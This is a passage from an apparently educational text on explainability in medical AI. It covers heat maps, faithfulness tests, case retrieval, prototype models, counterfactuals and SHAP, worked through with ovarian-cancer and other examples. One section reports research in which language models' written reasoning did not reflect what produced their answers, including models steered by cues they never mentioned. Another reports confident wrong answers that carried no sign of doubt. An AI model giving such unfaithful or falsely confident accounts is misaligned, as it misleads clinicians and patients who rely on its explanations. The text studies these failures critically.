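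Suppose the ultrasound network gives a second scan a low score. With the same weights, the four totals are 0.05, −1.5, −1.5 and −2.0. Setting the negative totals to zero leaves only the 0.05. Display software commonly rescales each map so that its highest value gets the deepest red. The top-left quarter of this scan would then look as red as the same quarter of the first, although its signal is forty times weaker. A doctor could easily conclude that the network had almost detected a tumour there.

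A fixed colour scale for all patients would prevent that mistake. The developer could also draw a second map of the evidence against cancer, since Grad-CAM can explain any output with a gradient, including the cancer score with its sign reversed. For the second scan, this map would have values of 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.0. A reader could then at least tell a scan with strong evidence against cancer from one with hardly any evidence either way, which isn't possible with the usual map.

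### Location without a reason

Suppose an X-ray classifier gives a patient a high score for a collapsed lung and the heat map is red over the upper chest. The network may have responded to air around the lung, or to the drain that doctors had already inserted to treat it. Both are in the same place, so the map would look equally convincing either way, but a classifier that detects drains will miss the untreated patients who most need an alert.

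Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their map could locate a cat, but its low resolution made it unclear why the network had called it a tiger cat. To add detail, they multiplied the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a method that works pixel by pixel. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted the animal's stripes and pointed ears. A later test gave reason to doubt that it was the much better explanation it appeared to be.

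### Breaking the model to test the map

If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map after each step. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heat maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

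Grad-CAM's maps changed when the network was randomised, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps from randomised networks as from trained ones, and these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. With Integrated Gradients, randomising the top layers destroyed the pattern of positive and negative values, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so a person looking at the map could have missed the change.

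Passing these checks shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. Failing them may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

### Comparing maps with radiologists

Medical studies more often test whether the coloured area matches the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group outlined them again to show how well humans agree. The study measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. It also measured the hit rate, the share of images in which the map's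 hottest point lay inside the radiologists' outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but in the preprint its average overlap was 27% lower than the human benchmark and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on small and irregularly shaped findings, and for lung lesions its overlap was 76% lower. Low resolution may be part of the reason. Grad-CAM's grid had 14 × 14 cells and the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered some 20,000 pixels. But for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56% higher than the radiologists'.

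Accurate classification did not guarantee that the heat map highlighted the right place. The network classified support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, more accurately than most other findings, with an area under the curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect), yet the map's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues explain that such a result does not show what went wrong. The map may correctly show that the network relies on something other than the device, the network may rely on the device while the map is wrong, or both may be at fault.

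The main comparison covers only true positives, so it can't show how heat maps look when the classifier misses a disease or raises a false alarm. In a second analysis that included these errors, overlap tended to rise with the network's confidence. Saporta and colleagues suggest that heat maps may be safer to use with confident positive results. But the correlation across all findings was only 0.29, too weak for a doctor to infer from a confident score that the map is accurate.

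### What newer tests find

A radiologist's outline is a standard for plausibility because it marks where an expert would look, not what the network used. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) measured both plausibility and faithfulness in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, a study of a group of inherited muscle diseases. They trained a classifier on 1,371 MRI images, of which it classified about 95% correctly. Its heat maps came from an attention gate rather than Grad-CAM. An attention gate is a part of the network that learns to give some regions more weight than others.

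A senior radiologist had outlined the diseased muscle in only five images. On average, 30% of the map's total heat fell inside the outline, ranging from 6% to 80% between images. When the program selected the hottest pixels, as many as the outline contained, an average of 39% were inside it. On the same two measures, SHAP maps of the same network averaged 18% and 20%. On a public collection of breast ultrasound images, where every lesion has an outline, the attention maps averaged 11% and 15%.

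Seven radiologists, most of them residents or clinical researchers, then judged the five maps. They complained of colour outside the muscles, missing areas and highlights that were "very broad and generic". None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Despite the model's accuracy, five said they distrusted it and the other two leaned that way. The radiologists' own outlines also differed considerably. For one image, 84% of the map's heat fell inside one radiologist's outline and none of it inside another's, so an overlap score can depend heavily on who drew the reference outline.

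To test faithfulness, Abbaspour Onari and colleagues blurred the images in steps of 10%, starting with either the hottest or the coldest pixels. If the map is faithful, blurring the hottest pixels first should lower the classifier's confidence much faster. The average difference between the two orders was 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. In single images it ranged from about −0.8 to +0.7, so in some images blurring the supposedly unimportant areas first lowered confidence far more. The maps therefore did poorly on both counts, although a classifier that uses evidence spread across the whole image could also produce an average near zero.

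Deletion tests can also mislead, because a blank square on a tissue slide looks like no real tissue. The score may change because the picture is strange rather than because evidence is missing, as Innani, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a breast MRI study, recommends filling deleted areas with more realistic replacements. For vision transformers, newer image networks that process an image as a set of patches, it recommends making the network ignore the deleted patches altogether, which few medical imaging researchers do yet.

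*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audits heat maps with three tests. It compares the maps with radiologists' outlines, checks whether they match the right location better than shifted or random boxes, and covers each of 256 image patches in turn to see whether the highlighted ones affect the output. Every medical vision-language model in the audit, which takes both images and text, failed at least one test. The ordinary chest X-ray classifiers used as controls passed all three. So heat maps can be faithful, and the poor result for muscle disease does not apply to every classifier. A hospital would need test results for the combination of classifier and mapping method it buys.

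Such results are still uncommon. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 14 studies. In five, the only evidence for the explanations was that they looked sensible, and none of the 14 measured how the explanations affected the people reading the mammograms. In a benchmark the review cites, the hottest point of Grad-CAM's map fell on the lesion in 41% of cases.

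### Two sources of written reasons

A written explanation can specify what a heat map leaves open, such as whether the network responded to fluid or to a drain. Whether the explanation is true depends partly on how the system produces it. In one arrangement, a classifier calculates the score and a language model only puts the explanation into words. For patient A, the language model might receive her risk score and feature contributions and write: "The score is high mainly because CA125 is well above the clinic average." A simple program could check that sentence against the numbers and reject any sentence that mentions an input the formula doesn't use. The explanation can be no more faithful to the classifier than the contributions it is based on. If the language model receives only the score and the patient's record, its stated reasons are guesses.

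In the other arrangement, a single language model reads the case and writes both the diagnosis and the reason. There is no separate list of contributions to check the reason against. In *From Answers to Arguments*, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to lay out a diagnosis as a formal argument, with evidence, alternatives, physiological justification and a statement of certainty. Other language models then graded the arguments. One seven-billion-parameter model scored 73 out of 100 for its reasoning but only 33 for its final diagnoses. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the scores show that an argument can be rated highly and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

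The quality of the prose is a poor guide to how a language model reached its answer, because the model learns to write text that resembles medical reasoning, and such text can be written for almost any conclusion. For patient B, it could write that a normal HE4 and an age of 40 make cancer unlikely, or that her CA125 is twice the reference point and needs investigation. Both explanations are true and medically sensible, but only the second would have led to the discovery of her cancer. A reader could not tell from either one what produced the model's answer.

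### Testing whether a written reason is faithful

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) explains that grading the text is not enough, because an explanation can be complete and correct even though the stated reasoning did not cause the answer. A tester has to change something and observe the effect. The review describes earlier experiments in which Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with biasing cues that the models never mentioned in their explanations.

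Testers can also alter the reasoning itself. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked commercial models to answer 100 medical exam questions with step-by-step explanations, then blanked out one step at a time and reran the model. It counted a step as causal only if removing it changed the answer. A related test replaces a step with a false one, but a changed answer is then harder to interpret, because the model may have used the step in its reasoning or deferred to what it took to be someone else's opinion. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) sets out controls to distinguish these explanations in medical vision-language models.

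The largest of the recent medical tests, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), altered exam questions as well as the models' reasoning. The researchers changed patients' age or sex, negated a finding, or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about chronic mountain sickness. The model's written reasoning still discussed the acute form, and its answer stayed the same. Across the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 73% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the explanation, which did not mention the new detail.

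That figure is hard to interpret because keeping the original answer was usually right. Two clinicians rechecked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. An explanation may also leave out a patient's new age because age doesn't matter to the question. Two other tests in the same study provide stronger evidence. Accuracy hardly changed when Xu and colleagues corrupted the written reasoning and let the model continue from it, and it did not fall when they asked for an answer with no reasoning. For these models and questions, the answer did not seem to depend much on the explanation that came with it.

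Most of the models were open and had 7 to 14 billion parameters, making them much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. For the three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Xu and colleagues could analyse only the answers. The results ranged from 26% for one model to 96% for another. The model with the 26% result answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly and often changed its answers, so its low figure was not a sign of careful reading.

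### Confident answers to hard cases

Newer and larger systems can still write a confident explanation for a wrong answer. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics and nearly all with an image to read. They chose only cases with a feature likely to mislead, such as a second fracture that is easy to overlook, so the failure rates are not everyday error rates. No group of doctors answered the same cases, so nobody knows how humans would have done. The researchers disclose that they may sell evaluations on the unpublished cases, which gives them an interest in the benchmark's reputation.

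An orthopaedic surgeon graded the 224 answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Only 47 answers passed, and all seven systems failed the same 11 cases. One was a 73-year-old woman with a painful, swollen knee after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. Most systems diagnosed a fracture next to the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone, from the same X-ray. Two recommended replacing the joint again, which the graders considered entirely unnecessary.

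None of the 177 failed answers included a statement of uncertainty, a request for a better image or a refusal to answer, so a doctor relying on signs of doubt would have caught none of the errors. Developers can train language models to state their uncertainty, but these systems, in the form available to the public, did not do so when they were wrong. Asking a second system would often not have helped either, because a majority chose the same wrong option in 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases.

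One case paired an X-ray with a false history. All seven systems selected the correct option, but the graders failed three of them for misreading the image. A doctor who checked only the final answers would have missed these errors, which could be found only by comparing the systems' explanations with the X-ray.

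## Similar cases and counterfactuals

A doctor who doubts a risk score can compare her patient with another. Some systems show her similar cases from the hospital's archive, along with those patients' eventual diagnoses. Others show a counterfactual, which is a version of her own patient changed as little as possible to get a different result from the classifier. Unlike the archived patients, the counterfactual patient doesn't exist, so the classifier's output is all anyone knows about that patient.

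### How a program finds similar cases

The program turns every patient into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It calculates the distance between the new patient's vector and each vector in the archive, then displays the cases with the smallest distances. In the ovarian-mass example, the vector could hold the three quantities in the formula: doublings of CA125 above 35, HE4 (1 if raised, 0 if normal) and decades of age above 50. Patient E, whose diagnosis is still unknown, becomes (1, 0, 0). A common measure of distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. If the archive contains only the other four women, the search gives this ranking:

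| Archive patient | Vector | Distance from E | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 0, −1) | 1.00 | cancer |
| D | (2, 0, −1) | 1.41 | benign |
| C | (−1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | benign |
| A | (3, 1, 1) | 2.45 | cancer |

The ranking depends on the units. If the program measured age in years instead of decades, C would become E's nearest neighbour, because both women are 50 and the other three would each be about 10 away. A doctor looking at the retrieved cases would not see which units the program used.

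Scans are usually compared using numbers from a late layer of a neural network, few of which have a meaning anyone can name. Two scans may be close because the tumours look alike or because the same machine produced them. If the network is the classifier itself, closeness at least reflects how the classifier represents the two patients. A separate network may retrieve cases that look similar to a radiologist but that the classifier represents differently, which would make the explanation plausible but not faithful.

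### Cases from one class or from all of them

The classifier raises no alert for E. Suppose the screen shows only the two nearest cases that share the predicted diagnosis, D and C, which are both benign. The result would seem well supported to the doctor even if E had cancer, because the program searches only benign cases.

A search through all classes ranks B first. B had the same CA125 and HE4 levels as E, and the classifier missed her cancer. This match gives the doctor a reason to investigate before accepting the lack of an alert for E, though it doesn't show that E has cancer.

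Searching all classes would not have helped B herself. When she was the new patient, her nearest neighbours among the other three women with known diagnoses would have been D and C, both benign. A larger archive would help only partly. If 18% of women with B's values have cancer, as her score implies, the three nearest cases will all be benign about 55% of the time (0.82³), and the ten nearest will all be benign about 14% of the time. Showing many more cases would reveal the conflict more reliably, but the doctor would then be reading a proportion, which for women this similar would be close to the 0.18 already on the screen.

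A developer could instead show the nearest case from each class. The doctor would then see an opposing case for every patient, even when the correct class is obvious, so the screen would also need to show each case's distance from the patient. Researchers have studied how clinicians respond to such displays, using retrieved images in dermatology and a prototype model for sonographers.

### Prototype models

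A prototype model learns a small set of representative patients, called prototypes, and classifies a new patient by her distance from them. In *ProtoMedX*, Lopez Pellicer, Mariucci and colleagues (2025) built one that classifies patients as having normal bone, osteopenia (moderate bone loss) or osteoporosis. They used spine scans and clinical records from 4,160 patients of Britain's National Health Service.

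ProtoMedX turns the scan into 256 numbers and turns 11 clinical features, such as age, weight and previous fractures, into another 64. It then combines the two sets of numbers into a single vector. It has six prototypes for each of the three classes. During training, it periodically moves each prototype to the vector of the nearest training patient, so that a clinician can look at a real case.

For a new patient, the program finds the three nearest prototypes and lets them vote. A prototype at distance d has a weight of e^(−d/τ), where τ is a setting that controls how quickly influence fades with distance. The confidence in the winning class c is its share of the total weight:

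C = [ Σ e^(−dᵢ/τ) over the prototypes of class c ] / [ Σ e^(−dⱼ/τ) over all three ]

Suppose the nearest prototype is an osteopenia case at distance 0.2, followed by two osteoporosis cases at 0.3 and 0.4. If τ is 0.1, their shares of the vote are 67%, 24% and 9%, so osteopenia wins even though two of the three prototypes are osteoporosis cases. If τ is 0.5, the shares are 40%, 33% and 27%, and osteoporosis wins with 60%. Clinicians therefore need to see the weights as well as the prototypes.

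The formula also gives the same shares when the same amount is added to all three distances, so a patient unlike any of the prototypes can receive the same confidence as one who closely resembles them. If all three prototypes belong to one class, the confidence should always be 100% by the formula. Yet in the published example of a correct osteoporosis result, three osteoporosis prototypes have weights of 0.523, 0.281 and 0.110, and the confidence is their sum, 91.4%. The program probably divided by the weights of more than three prototypes, which would make the confidence somewhat more informative than the formula suggests.

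In the tests, ProtoMedX classified 89.8% of patients correctly, compared with 89.6% when an ordinary network layer replaced the vote, so the prototypes did not reduce accuracy. Confidence was much higher on average for correct results (85.3%) than for errors (48.9%), but these averages don't show how many of the roughly 85 errors, among about 830 test patients, came with high confidence.

Most errors occurred near the boundaries between classes. Doctors define the classes by T-score, which compares a patient's bone density with that of healthy young adults. Osteopenia runs from −1.0 to −2.5, and osteoporosis lies below that. The osteoporosis prototypes had an average T-score of −3.48, well past the boundary, because the training is designed to push the classes apart. A patient at −2.4 may therefore not closely resemble any prototype, whereas a search of the full archive could return other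 borderline patients.

For misclassified patients, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues displayed prototypes from both the predicted class and the true class. In one case, the model classified a patient with osteoporosis as having osteopenia, with 47.0% confidence, and the mixed prototypes made the conflict visible. But the researchers selected these prototypes knowing the correct diagnosis. Without that knowledge, a clinic could get the same benefit only by showing the nearest prototypes from every class for every patient.

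The vote is faithful in that it produces the result, but it doesn't explain why two patients are close, and another part of the display could mislead clinicians about this. ProtoMedX flags clinical features on which a patient differs from the average for the predicted class. In the correctly classified osteoporosis example, it flagged a previous fracture with a deviation of 0.80, which Lopez Pellicer and colleagues present as justification for the diagnosis. If the record codes a fracture as 1 and no fracture as 0, a patient with a fracture gets 0.80 only when 20% of the osteoporosis group had one. The deviation measures how unusual the patient is for that class, but a clinician could easily mistake it for the strength of the evidence.

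### The smallest change that flips the result

Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. If x is the patient's data and f(x) her risk score, the program looks for a changed version x′ that satisfies:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) being on the other side of the threshold and x′ being an allowed patient

The last condition can hold age fixed, keep laboratory values within a possible range or require that x′ resemble real patients. For complicated models, programs often replace the strict condition on f with a penalty. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Isa, Boukari and Aliyu (2026) credit this approach to Wachter and colleagues. The search minimises the penalty for failing to flip the result plus a multiple of the squared distance. A related method, CLUE, searches for a small change that would make the classifier more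 certain.

The ovarian-mass formula is simple enough to solve by hand. The threshold of 0.30 corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.30/0.70), or −0.85. E's log-odds are −1.00, so she needs another 0.15 to reach the threshold. Each doubling of CA125 adds 1.0, so her CA125 would have to rise by 0.15 of a doubling, from 70 to 70 × 2^0.15, or about 78 U/mL. B needs 0.65 of a doubling, from 70 to just over 110. D, the false alarm, would fall below the threshold if her CA125 were 110 instead of 140. B and D have the same crossing point because they differ only in CA125.

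### How much 8 units of CA125 matter

E's gap of 8 U/mL is a rise of 11%. To judge whether that is large, the doctor needs to know how much CA125 varies when nothing important has changed. Coşkun, Aarsand and Jonker (2022), in *Within- and between-subject biological variation data for tumor markers*, measured this variation in healthy women who gave blood every week for ten weeks. A woman's level typically varied around her own average by 9.4% if she was under 50 and by 6.1% if she was over 50, and the measurement itself added 2.3%. A rise between two tests had to exceed 25.1% in the younger group or 16.4% in the older one before ordinary variation became an unlikely explanation. E is exactly 50, and her 11% rise is below both limits.

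Those women had average levels of about 9 to 12 U/mL, far below E's 70. Marques-Garcia, Boned and colleagues (2022), in *Critical review and meta-analysis of biological variation estimates for tumor markers*, warn that figures from healthy people have limited value for patients with cancer. The variation seems to be much larger among patients. *Biological variation and analytical imprecision of CA 125* (2000) puts it at 24.0% within a patient and 12.1% for the measurement, so a rise has to exceed 62.6% to be distinguished from this variation. The within-patient figure comes from 25 women whose ovarian cancer and marker levels were both steady, according to Tuxen, Sölétormos and Dombernowsky (2001), in *Serum tumour marker CA 125 in monitoring of ovarian cancer*. Estimates for healthy women also differ. *Assessment of biological variation and analytical imprecision* (1999) gives a limit of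 84.6%, more than three times the newer figures.

These numbers allow an estimate of how often a repeat test would flip the classifier's result even though the woman's underlying level had not changed. The estimates below assume that results scatter symmetrically on a logarithmic scale. The healthy-women column uses data from Coşkun and colleagues, with both age groups for E.

| Patient | CA125 now | Crossing point | Change needed | Chance of a flip, variation as in healthy women | Chance of a flip, variation as in patients with stable cancer |
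|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 70 | 78 | +11% | 13–22% | 39% |
| D | 140 | 110 | −21% | 4% | 26% |
| B | 70 | 110 | +57% | under 0.1% | 11% |

Neither group of women quite matches someone with an undiagnosed mass, so the true chances are uncertain, but E is a borderline case on either assumption. She might have triggered an alert if she had given blood on a different day, so a doctor would be wise to repeat the test. The laboratory could also matter. *Longitudinal evaluation of external quality assessment results*, which covers 2019 to 2023, describes considerable differences between manufacturers' CA125 tests.

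Single patients can vary even more. Tuxen and colleagues describe one woman whose CA125 ranged from 56 to 185 during chemotherapy although her cancer showed no clinical progression. Her pattern was unusual, but a 40-year-old with a normal HE4 and the same swings would repeatedly cross the 110 boundary. *Biological variation and analytical imprecision of CA 125* (2000) recommends comparing a new result with the same woman's earlier results when they exist. The ovarian-mass formula can't do that because it uses only one measurement.

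B's gap measures how far her CA125 would have to rise before the system raised an alert. It is five times E's, which a doctor could find reassuring even though B has cancer. At most, the gap shows that a repeat test is unlikely to change the output. It adds nothing about the disease beyond her risk score of 0.18.

The gap also depends on where the clinic sets its threshold. At 0.10, B would already have an alert with the same tumour, and her CA125 would have to fall to 43 to cancel it.

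### Impossible patients and competing answers

An unrestricted search for counterfactuals can produce impossible patients. A's other results are so high that she would need to be about −17 years old for her alert to disappear. A rule against changing age prevents this, but it also excludes some useful comparisons. For example, B's results would set off an alert in a woman of 54, which shows the doctor how much B's youth lowers the score. Holding age fixed makes sense when the counterfactual is meant to suggest an action, but makes less sense when it is meant to explain the score.

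A less obvious problem arises when each value is possible but the combination is unlikely. A's alert would also disappear if her CA125 were 19 while her HE4 stayed raised. Such a woman could exist, but if the training data included few like her, the classifier's output for her would be unreliable.

Images are harder still, because changing a few pixels may change a classifier's result without producing a picture of a healthier patient. Developers can use a generative model to keep the picture realistic. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (Mohr, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes using one for teaching. The program infers the hidden characteristics of a patient's X-ray, changes the diagnosis and generates the image again. Forty-two medical students and doctors used a sliding scale to choose which of two generated images showed the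 same patient with a given condition. They scored 67.0%, compared with the 50% they would have scored by leaving the slider in the middle. In a separate task they were less accurate with generated images than with real ones. The readers were inexperienced, so the scores may reflect their skill as much as the quality of the images. Unlike the counterfactuals calculated in this section, these images show what another disease might look like in that patient, which is not necessarily what would change a classifier's result.

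Even with sensible limits, a case may have several counterfactuals. B would get an alert if her CA125 rose above 110, if her HE4 were raised or if she were 54. Each of these changes a single input, so a program that counts changed inputs would rank them equally. A program that uses the distance measure from the archive example and can change CA125 and age together would change both. Its nearest counterfactual is a woman of about 42 and a half with a CA125 of about 101, which is closer to B by that measure but harder to explain. A screen that displays only one counterfactual gives the impression that its change is the one that matters.

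Doctors and patients may also read a counterfactual as treatment advice. If D's screen shows "no alert below 110", they may start to see a CA125 below 110 as a goal. But 110 only marks the classifier's boundary, and lowering CA125 does not itself treat any disease. It would also be a poor goal for monitoring, because if D's next result were 105, the alert would disappear although her estimated risk had fallen only from 0.38 to 0.29.

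### What perfect validity measures

Isa and colleagues claim to have solved part of this problem for breast cancer. They judge counterfactuals on validity (the share that flip the classifier's result), sparsity (how many inputs change), proximity (how close they are to the original patient), and plausibility (how closely they resemble real patients). Their method, FCA-CF, achieved a validity of 1.0, and they argue that this gives clinicians a basis for trust.

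Formal concept analysis (FCA) groups patients by the yes-or-no attributes they share and links the groups into a network called a lattice. The program finds the group closest to the patient, follows the shortest path to a group from the other class and changes the inputs that differ along the way. It then tries changing other inputs that influence the classifier. Finally, it reverses the changes one at a time and keeps every reversal that preserves the new result.

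In a test on 60 patients, FCA-CF changed 2.37 inputs on average. NICE, an older method that copies values from the nearest patient in the other class until the result flips, changed 11.87. FACE, which returns the nearest such patient, changed 55.68. FCA-CF has an advantage here because shorter counterfactuals are easier to read. Most of that advantage seems to come from the final clean-up step, since the average rose to 5.05 without it and only to 3.32 without the lattice. The descriptions of NICE and FACE include no such step, and adding one might narrow the gap.

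FCA-CF's perfect validity is less impressive because the program guarantees it by copying values, as NICE does, when its search fails. All the stripped-down versions of FCA-CF also scored 1.0, as did NICE and FACE. Validity is a sensible minimum requirement, since a counterfactual that doesn't flip the result is false, but a score that so many methods reach can't show that one of them deserves more trust.

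The data raise further doubts. Isa and colleagues call the 60 patients "benign", but all came from a collection of invasive breast cancers, and the label means lower risk. A patient counted as high-risk if her cancer was at stage III or IV, had reached the lymph nodes, had spread elsewhere or was triple-negative. The classifier received the same information, so its 98% accuracy is unsurprising, and a counterfactual may do little more than restate the definition of high risk. The inputs also included age, whether the patient had died and the number of days to death or of survival. The published counterfactual search holds none of these fixed. Isa and colleagues rate plausibility as "moderate" without measuring it, and leave a study with clinicians for future work.

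They nevertheless write that perfect validity makes every counterfactual "a genuinely achievable diagnostic transition". In their test, every transition ran from low risk to high risk, which no patient would want. More importantly, the transition is in the classifier's output and reveals little about the disease, as the ovarian-mass patients show. A's result would flip at a CA125 of 19, B's just above 110, C's at 78 and D's at 110. All four counterfactuals are valid, so the formula also has a validity of 1.0, yet the classifier missed B's cancer and raised a false alarm for D.

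## Explanations of correct and incorrect predictions compared

After a surgeon removes a mass and a pathologist examines it, developers know whether the classifier was right. They can then compare the explanations of its correct and incorrect predictions. If incorrect predictions had recognisable explanations, doctors could learn to spot them. But an explanation is calculated without using the true outcome, and it accounts for the score rather than for whether the score is right.

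Suppose another woman of 40 has a CA125 of 70 and a normal HE4, like patient B, but her mass is benign. Both women score 0.18, and their screens show the same feature contributions, similar cases and counterfactuals, although the prediction is wrong for B and right for the other woman.

The same is true of any method that uses only the classifier, the patient's data and a fixed reference group. Kernel SHAP's random sampling could produce slightly different contributions for the two women, but the differences would be unrelated to cancer.

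The next table extends the example to 200 women, 100 with A's values and 100 with B's, and gives each value's contribution relative to the clinic average. The scores are assumed to be calibrated, so 95 women in one group and 18 in the other have cancer.

| Women | Number | CA125 | HE4 | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's values, cancer (detected) | 95 | +2.0 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| A's values, benign (false alarm) | 5 | +2.0 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
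| B's values, cancer (missed) | 18 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| B's values, benign (correct) | 82 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The contributions can distinguish women like A from women like B, which the score already does, but not the 18 missed cancers from the 82 benign masses.

If a score matched the true frequency of cancer for every combination of inputs, the explanation would provide no further evidence about the outcome. Real classifiers are not this accurate, and two patients can get the same score for different reasons. A 50-year-old with a raised HE4 and a CA125 of 17.5 also scores 0.18. If cancer were more common among such women than the formula estimates, a clinician could tell from her explanation, but not from the score alone, that her score was too low. But someone would first have to establish that pattern from the outcomes of many similar women.

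### Missed ovarian cancers

The closest published counterpart to the ovarian-mass example, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Ovarian Cancer* (Ucuzal and Kıvrak, 2025), uses real blood tests. Ucuzal and Kıvrak trained classifiers on the records of 309 women who had surgery at a Chinese hospital, 140 of whom had cancer. Their best model combined many decision trees and used 19 inputs, including CA125, HE4 and age. It classified 89% of the women correctly and detected 82% of the cancers. They also examined the explanations of 27 false negatives.

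In about 70% of the missed cancers, HE4 and CA125 were only moderately raised. CA125 was typically between 35 and 100, and other features, such as a young age or a low level of the tumour marker CEA, often lowered the score further. B would roughly fit this description, although her HE4 was normal. The other 30% had unexpectedly low levels of both markers and no other remarkable features, so the score stayed near the model's average. Across all the missed cancers, the median size of the contributions from HE4 and CA125 was about 40% lower than in the detected cancers.

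Ucuzal and Kıvrak conclude that the errors occurred in clinically difficult groups rather than at random, namely in early tumours and types of cancer that produce little of either marker. This makes medical sense, but their data recorded neither the stage nor the type of cancer, so they could not check whether the missed tumours belonged to those groups.

The 40% difference is weaker evidence than it seems. Detected cancers score above the threshold and missed cancers score below it. Because contributions are additive, their total must be lower for the missed cancers. HE4 and CA125 are among the model's most influential inputs, so much of the difference is likely to appear in their contributions. This would happen even with a perfectly calibrated model. In the table above, the CA125 contribution falls from +2.0 in the detected cancers to 0 in the missed ones, although the formula is working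 correctly.

Measuring only the size of a contribution also hides its direction. HE4 contributes +0.9 for women like A and −0.6 for women like B. Its contribution is a third smaller for women like B, but more importantly, it counts against cancer rather than for it.

Ucuzal and Kıvrak compare the missed cancers only with the detected ones. A better comparison would match the missed cancers with benign masses that received similar scores. In the ovarian-mass example, this comparison shows no difference, and the developer learns that the formula provides no further information. In a real model, it might show that many missed cancers had a high HE4 offset by some other input, while benign masses with similar scores did not. That would be evidence that the model gives the other input too much weight.

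Ucuzal and Kıvrak's explanation for patient 127 shows why the matched comparison would be worth making. She was 66, with a CA125 of 260.3 and an HE4 of 531.8. Her HE4 contributed +2.05 to the log-odds of cancer, but a low level of AFP, another tumour marker, contributed −2.51 and largely determined the result. Her final log-odds of −1.99 correspond to a 12% probability of cancer. Elsewhere in the study, however, low AFP is associated with a higher risk, and high AFP is one of the features that lowered the scores of missed cancers. They also describe the model's result for this patient as malignant in one passage and benign in another.

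A developer who finds such a contradiction should check how the software codes the two diagnoses before looking for a medical explanation. The study's table of outcomes shows another sign of confusion, listing 161 true positives although only 140 women had cancer. Swapping the two labels makes the totals fit, but then the model missed 25 cancers, not 27. The two patterns may still hold, but these discrepancies make the percentages less certain.

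The same patient's result also had an anchor explanation, a rule under which the classifier's result should stay the same whatever the other inputs are. The result was benign if globulin, AFP, a liver enzyme and sodium each met a condition. The rule did not include HE4 or CA125, and its "precision" was 1.0. Ucuzal and Kıvrak suggest that rules with such high precision could support clinical decisions for small groups of patients. But an anchor's precision measures how consistently the classifier gives the same result when the rule holds, so it would still be 1.0 if the classifier were consistently wrong about these women.

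### One patient for each outcome

Many studies illustrate their explanations with a few chosen patients. *An Optimized and Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Prediction* (Nasrin, Asif and colleagues, 2026) presents one patient for each of the four outcomes. The table below gives each input's value, scaled from 0 to 1, with its contribution in brackets. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months.

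| | True positive | True negative | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| HbA1c | 0.40 (−0.42) | 0.56 (−0.56) | 0.56 (−0.50) | 0.47 (−0.76) |
| Blood glucose | 0.91 (+6.42) | 0.36 (−0.40) | 0.23 (−0.23) | 0.36 (−0.37) |
| Age | 0.67 (−0.08) | 0.64 (−0.06) | 0.65 (+0.11) | 0.99 (+1.03) |
| Body mass index | 0.38 (+0.56) | 0.31 (+0.51) | 0.53 (+1.20) | 0.17 (−0.13) |
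| Smoking history | (+0.10) | (−0.02) | (+0.06) | (−0.02) |
| High blood pressure | no (−0.03) | no (−0.05) | yes (+0.37) | no (−0.05) |
| Sum of listed contributions | +6.5 | −0.6 | +1.0 | −0.3 |

The false negative and the true negative both have low scores and the same glucose value. The patient with diabetes has the lower HbA1c and the lower body mass index. Only age clearly suggests which of the two is ill. A doctor who saw the two explanations without the outcomes would have little reason to override one result and accept the other.

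The explanation of the false positive doesn't account for its score. Subtracting the listed contributions from the log-odds of the two patients with low scores leaves a starting point of roughly −1. Adding the false positive's contributions, which total +1.0, brings the log-odds to about 0, or a probability of about 0.5, but the published probability is 1.00. The table omits gender and heart disease, but their contributions averaged only 0.08 and 0.19 in size, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. The software may have explained the raw score and then printed a probability that a later calibration step had changed. A hospital could catch this kind of mismatch before the diagnosis is known by adding up the contributions.

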